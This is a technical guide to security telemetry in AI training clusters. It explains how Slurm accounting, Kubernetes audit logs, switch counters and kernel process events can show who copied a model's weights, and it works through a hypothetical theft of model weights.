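# Security telemetry and logging in AI training clusters

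## What a training cluster consists of and what its logs must answer

An AI training cluster is a group of servers, from a few dozen to many thousands, that work together to train machine-learning models. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters, called weights, over weeks or months of computing. Most of the servers are compute nodes, each typically with eight GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. The cluster also has storage systems, several networks and a smaller set of servers, called the control plane, that administrators use to run the rest.

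All these machines report data about their own activity, called telemetry. Operators collect it mostly to find broken hardware, tune performance and bill users. For a security team, it is also the main evidence of whether someone has copied a model's weights. The weights of a very large model fit into a few terabytes of files, and whoever copies those files has the product of the whole training run.

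### The four zones

Training clusters are a type of high-performance computing (HPC) system. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-223, divides an HPC system into four zones.

People enter the cluster through the access zone, which holds login nodes for typing commands and submitting work, data transfer nodes for moving large files in and out, and sometimes web portals. Only this zone connects directly to outside networks.

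The computing zone holds the compute nodes and the fast network between them, which AI engineers call the fabric. The fabric is usually InfiniBand or RoCE, which runs over Ethernet. Both offer remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system.

The data storage zone holds parallel file systems such as Lustre, which spread files over many storage servers. Every compute node mounts these file systems like a local folder. Many training clusters add an object store, which keeps whole objects and serves them over a web interface, as Amazon S3 does. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft set of security controls for the same four zones, bars users from the storage servers and lets them reach their files only through client software on the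 nodes.

The management zone is only for administrators. It holds the scheduler (software, such as Slurm, that decides which job runs on which machines), the identity and time services, the configuration database and the log store for the whole system.

Separate networks run between the zones. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a real cluster of 63 nodes and 504 GPUs with three networks: InfiniBand for traffic between GPUs, a 200 Gbit/s RoCE network for storage, and Ethernet for management. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* lists four for a cluster of its DGX B300 servers, because management traffic there is split between two networks. One of these, the out-of-band network, carries only connections to the small control computers inside each server. Separating the networks helps performance, and it also helps a security team because a byte counter on a storage port measures little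 besides storage traffic.

### One job, from login to checkpoint

A job is one or more programs that a user submits to the scheduler. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) traces the path of a job through two Meta clusters, RSC-1 with about 16,000 GPUs and RSC-2 with about 8,000.

The researcher first logs in. The draft NIST overlay requires a second factor besides the password for this login, but allows later connections between nodes without one as long as the user's identity stays the same. The initial login is therefore the strongest proof of identity for everything that follows.

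The researcher then submits the job with a shell script or a Python wrapper. Slurm ranks the job by priority, which depends on the project's allocation, the job's age and other factors. It waits until it can assign all the GPUs at once, because a training program needs all its processes to start. It also tries to pick nodes that are close together on the network.

The program starts with one process per GPU. The processes load data from shared storage. If training is resuming, they also load the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights that often includes the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights). In each iteration they compute, exchange results over the fabric and update the weights. At intervals they save a new checkpoint, and each process writes its own piece, or shard. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint as a large set of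 shards, rather than one file, that ends up on durable storage such as Lustre or Amazon S3.

Jobs rarely finish without interruption. Meta's research clusters limit a job to seven days, and other work can displace it after two hours. If a failed health check kills a job, the system requeues it under the same job ID. A training run of several weeks therefore appears in the scheduler's records as a series of jobs, and one job ID can cover several starts on different nodes. To identify a particular start, an investigator needs the start time and node list as well as the job ID.

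Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 405B model, nearly eight a day. After each one, a legitimate job has to restart and read the model back from storage, so a complete read of the weights is by itself an ordinary event.

### Logs, metrics and audit records

A log is a time-stamped record of a single event, such as a login or a file being opened. A metric is a number sampled at intervals, such as a GPU's power draw or the bytes sent through a port. An audit record is a log entry that shows who did what to which object, and when.

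Operators need both logs and metrics even for maintenance. Lablup's cluster kept hundreds of metrics in Prometheus, a widely used collection system, alongside the fault codes that NVIDIA's GPU driver writes to the node's kernel log. Code 79, for example, means that the server has lost its connection to a GPU. Ten of the 17 failures in 55 days came with such a code, but the other seven, which included unreachable machines and loss of performance, did not. When the link between a GPU and its server falls back to a lower speed, the driver writes no code, and only a bandwidth metric shows the drop.

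A fault code is a log entry but not an audit record, because it identifies a machine and a fault but no person. Metrics have the same limitation. If a metric shows that a node read 2 TB between 02:10 and 02:15, then to identify a suspect the security team must look up which account held the node at that time, and it still won't know which files were read. An audit record of each file opened would give the account, file and time in one line. However, a parallel job can generate the same event on a thousand nodes at once, and Guo and colleagues warn in the draft overlay that heavy logging may slow the whole system.

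### Records from inside and outside a machine

A compute node writes its own kernel log, login log and list of running processes. Anyone who gains administrator rights on the node (root on Linux) controls the operating system that produces these records, so from then on they are weak evidence of what happened on the node.

Other devices observe the same node from outside:

- The management controller is a small computer inside the server. As Guo and colleagues explain, it works independently of the server's main processor, firmware and operating system, and administrators use it to monitor the machine and switch it on and off.
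- A network switch counts the bytes that pass through the port to which the node connects.
- A storage server receives every request that the node makes for its data.
- A network-card processor, or DPU, is a separate computer on the card through which the node's traffic passes.

Records kept by devices outside the host, such as network switches, survive a compromise of the host because each device has its own processor, memory and software. Root access on a node gives an intruder no rights on the switch, so erasing the node's logs leaves the switch's byte count unchanged. Outside records also cover activity that the node doesn't log. RDMA transfers may bypass the node's kernel and its protections, so even an uncompromised node can lack a log of them, but counters on the network ports still record the number of bytes sent.

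The main weakness of logs collected outside the compute node is that they often don't identify the user. A switch can log a port number but not a user. A storage server receives a user ID, but in most HPC file systems the node that mounts the file system enforces the access rules, so the ID is only as trustworthy as the node that sent it. The scheduler's record of which account held the node provides an independent check on the ID.

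NVIDIA, which sells DPUs under the name BlueField, claims that monitoring on them continues when the host is compromised and that attackers cannot tamper with it. The claim seems safer for records of network traffic than for records of processes and file access. A DPU that forwards the node's traffic can count it directly, but NVIDIA's Argus software observes processes and file access by reading the host's memory, which the host's kernel writes and could falsify if compromised.

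Shared credentials can also undermine independence. Guo and colleagues warn that root access on one compute node may give root access to every system in the HPC zones, depending on the configuration. On a cluster set up that way, the storage server is a separate machine, but the same credentials control it. Using separate administrator accounts for storage, switches and management controllers fixes this. So does keeping a copy of the logs in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which a security team uses to collect and search logs, if the cluster's administrators cannot access it.

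Promptly copying logs off a node protects the node's own logs too, because an intruder there cannot reach the copies. However, some compute nodes have no local disk, and according to the draft overlay, they have nowhere durable to keep logs while the central log service is down. An alert when a node stops sending logs at least shows when the gap began.

### The five questions

A security team that investigates a suspected theft needs to answer five questions from its records.

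1. Who ran what? The answer links an account to a program, a set of nodes, and a start and end time. The scheduler holds most of it.
2. Who read the weights? Restarts, evaluations and ordinary research all read them too, so the team needs the account and the job behind each read, and a byte total will not do.
3. Who acted as administrator? An administrator can change permissions, logs and the scheduler itself, so the answer decides how far the team can trust the rest. Guo and colleagues caution in the draft overlay that cutting the logs of privileged actions may be riskier than dropping other events.
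4. What left the cluster? Data transfer nodes often have no conventional firewall in their path, because it would slow them down, and then no firewall log covers the largest flows. The draft overlay suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic while the original passes unhindered.
5. In what order did it happen? A login after a large read means something different from a login before it, and the records come from machines whose clocks may disagree.

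The usual guidance is more useful for some of these questions than for others. Following advice from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the draft overlay gives logging in the management zone the highest priority, then the access zone, with data storage and computing last. This order makes sense for a general research machine, since whoever controls the management zone controls the rest. But on a training cluster, data storage and computing are the zones where someone would read and copy the weights. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) have since published the final overlay, and a later section compares it with the logging developed here.

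### The example cluster and the example case

All worked numbers from here on refer to a hypothetical cluster of 1,024 compute nodes with 8 GPUs each. Its 8,192 GPUs make it about the size of Meta's RSC-2. Each node has eight 400 Gbit/s fabric ports, as in Lablup's cluster, for a total of 400 GB/s. The cluster has a Lustre-type parallel file system and an S3-type object store. Another 60 servers handle control, login and storage, and 300 staff have accounts.

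The cluster trains a model with 1 trillion parameters. Han and colleagues explain how to calculate checkpoint size. Training uses 16-bit weights, which take 2 bytes per parameter. Adam, a common optimizer, also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight and two 32-bit running values (the first and second moments), which take 4 bytes each.

| What is saved | Bytes per parameter | Example model |
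|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights only | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit weights and two optimizer values | 12 | 12 TB |
| Both of the above | 14 | 14 TB |

The example cluster saves the 12 TB version as its full checkpoint and keeps the 2 TB of 16-bit weights as a separate copy. Published checkpoint sizes are consistent with this. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 GB for a model of 70 billion parameters, or 14 bytes per parameter, and *LLMTailor* (2026) puts a checkpoint at at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Spread over 8,192 GPUs, 12 TB comes to about 1.5 GB per GPU. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its own training, reports 1 MB to 4 GB per GPU, written in bursts that briefly saturate the storage network.

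In the example case, someone submits a small job from a researcher's account that has permission to read the model. The job reads the 2 TB of weights from storage and sends them to a machine outside the cluster. At first, the security team does not know whether the researcher submitted the job or someone else did so with the researcher's stolen credentials.

The size of the stolen copy alone would not draw attention. Lablup counted 406 bursts of checkpoint writing in 55 days, or about seven a day. At that rate, the example model's training writes nearly 90 TB daily, and the stolen copy is just over 2 percent of that. A small job would not be unusual either, since users of RSC-1 submit 7,200 jobs on an average day and most jobs on Meta's two clusters are small. The timing is more distinctive. Reading the copy over a single 200 Gbit/s storage link takes at least 80 seconds, and sending it out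 over a 10 Gbit/s external line would take about 27 minutes.

The case and the cluster are both hypothetical. Each of the following sections shows the traces the case leaves in the records that section covers, and the section on clocks combines them into one timeline.

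## Recording who ran which job in Slurm

The example cluster schedules jobs with Slurm, so Slurm's records are the main source on who ran what. Many of the settings that make these records useful as evidence are off by default, including accounting. Slurm keeps no accounting records unless the operator sets the AccountingStorageType parameter, according to Debian's packaged copy of the manual for *slurm.conf*, Slurm's main configuration file.

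### The daemons and what each one writes

Slurm runs as several background programs, or daemons. The controller, slurmctld, runs on a control-plane server, where it schedules jobs and logs its own activity. By default, it clears a finished job from memory after only 300 seconds, according to *slurm.conf* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm.

On every compute node, slurmd starts the job's processes and measures the resources they use. Its log is on the node, so anyone with root there can change it.

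Slurm keeps the lasting record in a MySQL or MariaDB database, which everything else reaches through a third daemon, slurmdbd. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* explains that without slurmdbd, every user command that reads accounting data would need the database password.

If slurmdbd stops responding, the controller queues its records and sends them later, but it drops records once the queue is full. The default limit is 10,000 messages, or twice the maximum job count plus four times the node count if that is larger. For the example cluster, the limit is 24,096. At 7,200 jobs a day, as on Meta's RSC-1, and at least four messages per job (the start and end of the job and of one program in it), the queue fills within about 20 hours. If the database fails on Friday evening, the security team can therefore lose most of the weekend's job records. A simple alert on the lost connection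 gives staff time to restore it before the queue fills.

### One job from submission to exit

A user submits a batch script with the command sbatch, or starts work interactively with srun or salloc. The request carries a credential that proves the user's ID, usually from a service called MUNGE. MUNGE credentials expire after a few minutes, so the machines' clocks must be roughly in sync. Once the controller has assigned nodes, slurmd starts the script. Each program the script launches through srun becomes a job step with its own accounting entry.

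The command sacct prints the result. SchedMD's *sacct* documentation lists more than 100 fields, about a dozen of which matter as evidence. The table shows those dozen with their values for the example case. The user and project names are invented.

| Field | What it records | Example case |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | Number of the job, which stays the same after a requeue | 4182907 |
| SLUID | Identifier of one particular run of the job | One value, as the job ran once |
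| User | Login name | res117 |
| Account | Project that pays for the job | evals |
| SubmitLine | Full submission command | sbatch --nodes=1 --exclusive eval.sh |
| Submit | Time of submission | Tuesday, 02:08:12 |
| Start, End | Times at which the job began and ended | 02:08:40, 02:44:03 |
| NodeList | Nodes assigned | node0713 |
| ReqTRES, AllocTRES | Resources requested and assigned | 1 node; 1 node with 8 GPUs |
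| State, ExitCode | How the job ended | COMPLETED, 0:0 |
| TRESUsageInTot | Total input | 2 TB from Lustre |
| TRESUsageOutTot | Total output | 2 TB through the Ethernet port |

Slurm's "Account" field records a billing project and is easy to confuse with the "User" field, which records the login account. The SLUID distinguishes the runs of a requeued job because it changes with every restart. sacct prints only the latest run unless the analyst adds the -D option.

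Slurm needs extra configuration to record the GPU count and the byte totals. By default it tracks CPUs, memory, nodes and a few other resources, but not GPUs, so the operator must add gres/gpu to the list of tracked resources. Lustre and network traffic each need a plugin, an entry in the same list and a sampling interval, because the default interval of zero turns sampling off. Both counters cover the whole node, so they are accurate for a job only if it had the node to itself. SchedMD considers the overhead of sampling every 30 seconds unlikely to be noticeable for programs with fewer than 10,000 tasks. A training run across the whole example cluster has 8,192 tasks, one per GPU.

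### Settings that turn accounting into evidence

sacct has no field for the submit host, the machine from which the user submitted the job. To record it, the operator can add AuditRPCs to the controller's debug flags, which makes the controller log the originating address, authenticated user and type of every incoming request. The entry has no job ID, so the analyst matches it to the job by user and time. In the example case, the entry shows that res117 submitted a job from the login node login02 at 02:08:12, so the security team can check that node's login log next. The flag adds a log line for every request, including routine status queries, and according to Debian's copy of the manual, more logging may slow the controller. The Network and NetworkRaw debug flags can write passwords and tokens into the log, so they are unsuitable for auditing.

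The cli_filter/syslog plugin records submissions on the client side, writing the options of each sbatch, srun or salloc command and the user's environment variables to the system log. It adds no load to the controller, but it depends on software on the login node, so the controller's log is the better reference if the two disagree.

With the flags job_script and job_env, Slurm stores each batch job's script and the environment variables at submission. In the mailing-list post *enabling job script archival*, DelVento (2023), a Slurm administrator, mentions a default limit of 4 MB per script and accepts the extra disk space and database load. At 7,200 jobs a day, scripts averaging 10 KB would add 72 MB a day, and scripts at the 4 MB limit would add 29 GB. The database server must also accept packets larger than the maximum script size.

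sacct prints a stored script only for a job that the analyst names, so it can't search a month of scripts for a path or a host name. Some sites therefore archive scripts elsewhere. In SchedMD's *Store Job Scripts in Slurm Database*, a support ticket, the administrator Andy Georges suggested two such tools in 2019 and had doubts about putting scripts in the accounting database at all. For a security team, a separate searchable copy seems worth having even now that Slurm can store scripts itself.

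**Job-submit plugins** run inside the controller at every submission. The `logging` plugin records selected submission and modification parameters. Another plugin runs a Lua script written by the site, which can, for instance, log each request to use a sensitive group of nodes. The controller holds internal locks while the Lua script runs, so most of its other work waits. At 7,200 submissions a day, a script that takes 10 milliseconds blocks the controller for 72 seconds a day. A script that takes a full second, perhaps because it queries a remote service, blocks it for two hours a day.

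**Job-completion export.** When a job ends, the controller can also send a record of it to a text file, a script, an Elasticsearch server or Kafka, a message system that many SIEMs can read. This copy is useful for security because it can be kept where the people who run the accounting database can't reach it, although SchedMD describes the export as probably redundant on a cluster that already keeps accounting records. With Kafka, the operator should set requeue_on_msg_timeout, since the plugin otherwise discards messages it can't deliver in time. Because the record is sent only when the job ends, it can arrive a week after the job started if jobs may run for seven days, as on Meta's clusters.

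**Prolog and epilog scripts.** A prolog script on the controller avoids that delay by writing a record when the job starts. Slurm can also run an epilog script as root on every node when the job ends, for example to save the node's logs. A node can't take another job until its epilog finishes, so a 10-second epilog after a job on all 1,024 nodes uses up 23 GPU-hours. A script on the controller writes one record per job and avoids most of this lost time.

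Slurm never deletes job records by default, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*. Operators tend to change this when the database grows and slows down. The ArchiveJobs setting is off by default, so a purge destroys the records unless someone turns it on. The same setting controls whether stored scripts and environments are archived unless the operator chooses otherwise, according to ManKier's *slurmdbd.conf*. The archive directory defaults to /tmp, which is a poor place to keep evidence. A purge period of "365days" removes old records in small daily batches, while "12months" removes a month's worth at once and puts more load on the database.

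### Gaps, and the record that closes each

A stored script may not show what a job ran, because it may contain only a line such as "python eval.py", and the database doesn't hold eval.py. The job's name may not help either, because the user chooses it. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) measured how many processes jobs start, using a tool that loads a small library into each new process and reports the program's path, its libraries, a fingerprint of the file and the Slurm job ID. Twelve volunteers on the European supercomputer LUMI ran 13,448 jobs with the tool, and those jobs started 2,317,859 processes, about 172 each. At that ratio, the example cluster would produce 1.2 million process records a day.

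SIREN is a useful model for a security team's job records, but it isn't an audit system. It covered only users who opted in, its library can't observe programs that don't load shared libraries, and network losses left fields missing in about 0.02 percent of jobs. Kernel logs of process starts capture what ran more reliably, provided that each entry includes the job ID.

**Logins to compute nodes outside a job.** If users can log in to any node over SSH, they can run programs there that no job record covers. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* describes a login module that refuses the connection unless the user has a job running on that node. If the user has one, the module places the session in a step of that job called "extern", and Slurm includes the session's resource use in the job's total. Slurm creates the extern step only if the operator has set PrologFlags=contain.

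The module has weaknesses as a source of evidence. Root can always log in, and a common configuration lets administrators bypass the module too. When a user with several jobs on a node connects from a login node, the module by default tries to attach the session to the newest job, which may be the wrong one. It also doesn't record the commands typed. The node's SSH log, copied promptly to the SIEM, covers the logins, including those that bypass the module, and session recording covers the commands.

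Slurm records jobs by user name, so if six engineers submit training runs from a shared "pretrain" login, the records show one user. The simplest fix is to have people submit under their own names and assign their jobs to a common project. Where a shared login is unavoidable, each engineer should log in personally and then switch to it. The login node then has a record of the switch, which an analyst can match to the job submission by time and host.

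**Secrets in stored environments.** Researchers often keep access keys for object stores and other services in environment variables. With job_env on, those keys end up in the accounting database and its backups, which makes the database a target for attackers. cli_filter/syslog also sends them to the system log. Storing scripts but not environments is probably the better default, with a site-written filter that logs only a few harmless variables, such as the software environment in use. Keys that expire within hours limit the damage if some are recorded anyway. Submission commands can also contain secrets, and by default every user can view everyone's accounting data. With PrivateData=jobs set in the database daemon's configuration, ordinary users can see only their own job records, while coordinators can also see jobs in the projects they manage.

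Slurm's sacctmgr tool can change a finished job's comment, "extra" text and derived exit code. AuditRPCs also works on slurmdbd, where it logs the address and user behind each such request. Someone with the database password can bypass slurmdbd and change any field with SQL, and no Slurm log will show it. The database server's audit log, sent to a machine that the database administrators don't control, and the job-completion export close this gap. Comparing the export with the accounting table each night exposes missing jobs and altered times or users. A mismatch can also come from an outage that dropped records, so the controller's log is worth checking before anyone accuses an administrator.

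### Three queries on the example case

An analyst starts by extracting 90 days of records.

```
sacct -a -D -P -S 2026-06-17 -E 2026-09-16 \
  -o SLUID,JobID,User,Partition,Submit,Start,End,NodeList,AllocTRES,TRESUsageInTot,Restarts
```

The dates are necessary because sacct otherwise starts at midnight of the current day. The common option -X, which hides job steps, would make the byte totals zero. SchedMD warns against running sacct in a loop, since enough calls at once can make slurmdbd unresponsive. It is better to load the output into a table, add up the bytes for each job and run every query there.

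```sql
-- Size: job read over 3 times the user's previous maximum
SELECT j.sluid FROM jobs j
WHERE j.read_bytes > 3 * COALESCE(
  (SELECT MAX(h.read_bytes) FROM jobs h
   WHERE h.username = j.username AND h.submit < j.submit), 0);

-- Nodes: user's first job in this group of nodes
SELECT j.sluid FROM jobs j
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM jobs h
  WHERE h.username = j.username AND h.node_group = j.node_group
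    AND h.submit < j.submit);

-- Hours: user's first submission between 00:00 and 06:00
SELECT j.sluid FROM jobs j
WHERE j.restarts = 0 AND EXTRACT(HOUR FROM j.submit) < 6
  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM jobs h
    WHERE h.username = j.username AND h.restarts = 0
      AND EXTRACT(HOUR FROM h.submit) < 6 AND h.submit < j.submit);
```

The size query catches the example job only because it measures bytes. The job's GPU use is ordinary, at one node for 35 minutes. But if the researcher's largest earlier read was 150 GB, the job's 2 TB is 13 times as much, and the query flags it. The query would also flag a researcher evaluating the full model for the first time, an engineer converting the weights to another format, and a new employee's first job that reads any data. Comparing a job's resource use with known types of work, which a later section covers, removes some of these false alarms.

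The node query misses the example job because it ran in the group of nodes that the researcher always uses. Checking for individual nodes that are new to a user would flag many ordinary jobs, because the scheduler usually picks the node. If it picked at random, a user with 200 earlier single-node jobs would get a node that was new to them 82 percent of the time. The group query is more useful on nodes with special access, such as a route to outside networks. It wrongly flags people who change teams, and it flags everyone after an operator renames a group.

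The hours query catches the example job if the researcher has never submitted at night before. It uses the submission time because the start time depends on the queue. It also skips restarts, since Slurm resets the submission time when it requeues a job. If it counted them, at the failure rate Meta saw with Llama 3, about two interruptions a night would look like early-morning submissions. The remaining false alarms come from deadlines, travel and scheduled pipelines.

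At 7,200 jobs a day, a query that wrongly flags 1 percent of them produces 72 false alerts a day. Alerting only when a job matches both the size query and the hours query would reduce that to less than one a day if the two queries' errors were independent. They aren't quite independent, because a researcher who stays up late to evaluate a new model for the first time matches both.

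## Recording activity in Kubernetes and Ray

Some AI clusters run their jobs on Kubernetes instead of Slurm. Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. It starts containers in groups called pods, and each pod runs on a single node. Ray is a Python framework that spreads one program over many machines, and it can run on top of either Kubernetes or Slurm.

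Neither Kubernetes nor Ray has an equivalent of Slurm's accounting database. When someone deletes a finished pod, Kubernetes removes its entry, and the lasting record of who ran it is the API server's audit log. That log stays empty until the operator configures an audit policy file and a log destination.

The example cluster uses Slurm. The Kubernetes numbers here are for a hypothetical version of it in which the same 1,024 nodes run Kubernetes and the account res117 submits the same evaluation job.

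### From request to running pod

The API server is a control-plane program that handles every normal request to read or change the cluster's state. Users usually reach it with a command-line tool, kubectl. When res117 submits the job, the request passes through five steps:

1. The server authenticates the request, for example by a certificate or token, and attaches a user name and groups to it.
2. The audit handler receives the request and opens an audit event.
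3. The server checks whether the user has permission, usually under role-based access control (RBAC) rules.
4. Admission controllers, which enforce site rules, may change the request or reject it.
5. The server writes the new object to the cluster's database, etcd, and replies.

Since the audit handler comes before the permission check, refused requests also leave records.

The job controller creates a pod for the new job object. The Kubernetes scheduler then assigns the pod to a node, where an agent called the kubelet starts the containers and reports their status. All three make their own requests to the API server, so the audit log records each under its own name. The record of the pod's creation shows the job controller as the user, and res117 appears only in the job's records. To trace a pod to a person, an analyst follows the owner reference in the body of the pod's creation record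 back to the job.

### Stages and levels

Kubernetes can record an audit event at up to four stages of a request. RequestReceived occurs when the audit handler receives the request. ResponseStarted occurs only for long-running requests, after the server sends the response headers but before it sends the body. ResponseComplete occurs when the response ends, and Panic occurs when there is an internal server error.

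The policy assigns each request one of four levels, which determine how much the record contains:

| Level | User, time, object and action | Request body | Response body |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Metadata | Yes | No | No |
| Request | Yes | Yes | No |
| RequestResponse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Kubernetes API server checks each request against the audit policy's rules in order and applies the first that matches. According to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, a request that matches no rule gets the level None, so a policy without a catch-all rule at the end can leave requests unlogged. Auditing also uses memory because the server keeps some context for every request. The amount depends on the configuration, according to Kubernetes.

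### One record, field by field

This is the record of the job submission, with the two bodies shortened:

```json
{
  "level": "RequestResponse",
  "auditID": "6f0c2d1e-83b5-4a57-9d0e-1c7a52e4b9f3",
  "stage": "ResponseComplete",
  "requestURI": "/apis/batch/v1/namespaces/evals/jobs",
  "verb": "create",
  "user": {"username": "res117",
           "groups": ["evals", "system:authenticated"]},
  "sourceIPs": ["10.20.0.12"],
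  "userAgent": "kubectl/v1.36.0 (linux/amd64)",
  "objectRef": {"apiGroup": "batch", "resource": "jobs",
                "namespace": "evals", "name": "eval"},
  "responseStatus": {"code": 201},
  "requestObject": {"...": "job as submitted"},
  "responseObject": {"...": "job as stored"},
  "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-09-15T02:08:12.301442Z",
  "stageTimestamp": "2026-09-15T02:08:12.318907Z",
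  "annotations": {"authorization.k8s.io/decision": "allow"}
}
```

The `auditID` is the same at every stage of a request, so an analyst can use it to match the start of a long request with its end. The `verb` and `objectRef` fields give the action and its target, here the creation of a job called "eval" in the namespace "evals", a named partition of the cluster. Code 201 means the server created the object.

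The `user` field records the identity that the server authenticated. Kubernetes lets an administrator with the right role act under another user's name, in which case `user` still records the administrator and `impersonatedUser` records the other user's name. A shared administrator certificate causes the same problem as a shared Slurm login, because everyone who uses it has the same `username`.

`sourceIPs` can list several addresses when the request came through a proxy. The API server observed only the last one itself, so that address is the most trustworthy. `userAgent` is the client's own description of itself, which helps to sort ordinary traffic but doesn't prove what the client is.

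The times are in UTC, which the example cluster also uses for Slurm. The request body holds the container image, the command and the number of GPUs requested. The response body adds the unique ID that the server assigned to the object, which distinguishes a job from a later one that a user creates with the same name after deleting the first.

### An audit policy for a GPU cluster

The policy below keeps full bodies for the objects that determine what runs and who may run it.

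```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
omitStages: ["RequestReceived"]
omitManagedFields: true
rules:
# Node heartbeats and health checks
- level: None
  userGroups: ["system:nodes"]
  resources:
  - group: coordination.k8s.io
    resources: ["leases"]
- level: None
  nonResourceURLs: ["/healthz*", "/livez*", "/readyz*"]
# Bodies that contain credentials
- level: Metadata
  resources:
  - group: ""
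    resources: ["secrets", "configmaps", "serviceaccounts/token"]
  - group: authentication.k8s.io
    resources: ["tokenreviews"]
# What runs, and who may run it
- level: RequestResponse
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete", "deletecollection"]
  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["pods", "pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
  - group: batch
  - group: ray.io
  - group: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
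# Where a pod ran and how it ended
- level: Request
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch"]
  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["pods/binding", "pods/status"]
# Everything else
- level: Metadata
```

Heartbeats are not recorded because there are so many of them and they have almost no value as evidence. Each node renews a small "lease" object every 10 seconds to show that it is alive, so 1,024 nodes make 8.8 million requests a day. At 1 KB per record, logging them would take about 9 GB a day. By comparison, 7,200 single-node jobs a day produce 720 MB if each leaves 100 KB of records from submission to deletion. Omitting the RequestReceived stage avoids a duplicate of nearly every record, but loses any record of requests that were in progress when the server crashed.

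The rule for `pods/binding` and `pods/status` is easy to leave out, but without it the log lacks where a pod ran and when and how it ended, which Slurm records in a single line. The scheduler chooses a node only after a controller creates the pod, so the node's name is only in the body of the later binding request. The kubelet's status updates contain the container's ID, exit code, and start and end times.

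Secrets are the Kubernetes objects that hold passwords, keys and tokens. For example, KubeRay, an add-on for running Ray on Kubernetes, puts the Ray cluster's token in a Secret. The values are only base64-encoded, which anyone can reverse, so a full record of a request to read a Secret would copy them into the log store and its backups. A full record of a token review, the request by which a service checks a user's token, would copy that token too. The Metadata level leaves out these contents but still records which user read which secret and when. However, a single list request returns every secret in a namespace, and its record doesn't include their names, so an analyst has to treat it as a read of all of them.

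Pod bodies can also leak credentials if a researcher writes an access key directly into an environment variable. An admission rule that rejects such pods and accepts only references to Secrets keeps the keys out of the log.

The cluster operator turns on the Kubernetes audit log with the API server options `--audit-policy-file` and `--audit-log-path`, or sends events to another machine through a webhook. The webhook's buffer holds 10,000 events by default, and the server drops events when the buffer is full. The operator can detect this loss with an alert on the server's count of audit errors.

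In a managed Kubernetes service, the cloud provider runs the API server and usually sets the audit policy, and the customer mainly decides whether to keep the logs. Amazon EKS sends no audit logs to the customer's log service until the customer enables them. Google's GKE always records changes, but by default it doesn't log most reads, including reads of secrets. Microsoft's AKS keeps no audit log until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, and one of its two audit log categories omits reads. A team can check any of these services by reading a dummy secret and searching for the record.

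### Which audit events deserve an alert

Elastic, which sells a SIEM and a process sensor, matched its detection rules against public accounts of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which the attacker gained a foothold in a Kubernetes pod. It recommends watching the audit log for:

- reads and lists of secrets, above all across the whole cluster or in quick succession
- requests for new service-account tokens, the credentials that programs in pods use
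- requests in which an account asks for a list of its own permissions
- new pods that run in privileged mode or mount a folder of the node itself (a hostPath volume)

Elastic matched the rules after the fact and replayed the attack with mock data, so its account includes no detection or false-alarm rate. A training cluster would need exceptions to the rules because pods often mount the parallel file system through a hostPath volume, and GPU and network driver pods run in privileged mode by design. An alert on every hostPath mount would fire on nearly every training job, but alerts limited to paths outside a short approved list would be rare enough to investigate.

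### What the API audit log misses, and kernel-level process events

The API server records requests to itself. It has no view of what happens inside a container, on a node or on the network.

`kubectl exec` opens a session inside a running container, much as SSH does on a server. The audit log records the user, the pod, the session's start and end, and the first command, such as "bash", but not anything the user typed afterwards.

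Kernel-level process events fill most of this gap. Whenever a program starts, the Linux kernel handles a system call named execve, and a sensor can record the program's path, arguments, user ID, parent process and start time. Linux has a built-in audit system for this, which one rule turns on:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -k proc
```

This rule covers only 64-bit programs, so a node that allows 32-bit programs needs a second rule. The built-in system doesn't record which container a process belongs to. Sensors based on eBPF, a way of running small checked programs inside the kernel, can add the pod's name, so they suit Kubernetes better. Tetragon and Falco are open-source examples. On Slurm nodes, a sensor can usually get the job ID from the name of the process's control group, the kernel's unit for limiting resources.

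In the example case, process events from node0713 show the batch script starting Python with the argument eval.py at 02:08:41. At 02:12:30 they show a file-transfer program with an outside machine's address on its command line. Both events have job number 4182907. Slurm's accounting shows only that the job sent 2 TB, but the events show which program sent the data.

At the earlier estimate of 1.2 million process starts a day and 2 KB per event, the example cluster would record 2.4 GB of events a day, or a little over 2 MB per node. A long training run should add little, since it starts most of its processes at the beginning and then computes for days.

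Process events miss commands built into the shell and code that runs inside an existing Python process, because neither starts a new program. Session recording does capture the typed commands. Someone with root on the node can stop the sensor, so its events, like the node's other logs, need prompt copying off the node and an alert if they stop arriving.

Elastic also recommends an alert when a service process starts an unexpected child, such as a shell or a download tool. This works well for a pod that runs one fixed program but would produce many false alarms on research nodes, where Python programs routinely start shells. Elastic adds that an attacker's commands may appear under a legitimate service account, so an ordinary user name on a process event doesn't show that the event is harmless.

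Administrators can also log in to a node and start containers through its container runtime, the software that the kubelet uses. Neither this nor a request sent straight to the kubelet passes through the API server. The node's SSH log records the login, and process events record the runtime command. Regularly comparing the containers running on each node with the pods registered with the API server reveals any container started another way. The kubelet's log and the firewall records for its port cover direct requests to it.

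The audit log doesn't record network traffic between pods or to destinations outside the cluster. Many Kubernetes network plugins can export flow records, which give the two endpoints, the time and usually the number of bytes. Flow records don't cover RDMA traffic, so the team needs the counters on the fabric ports for that.

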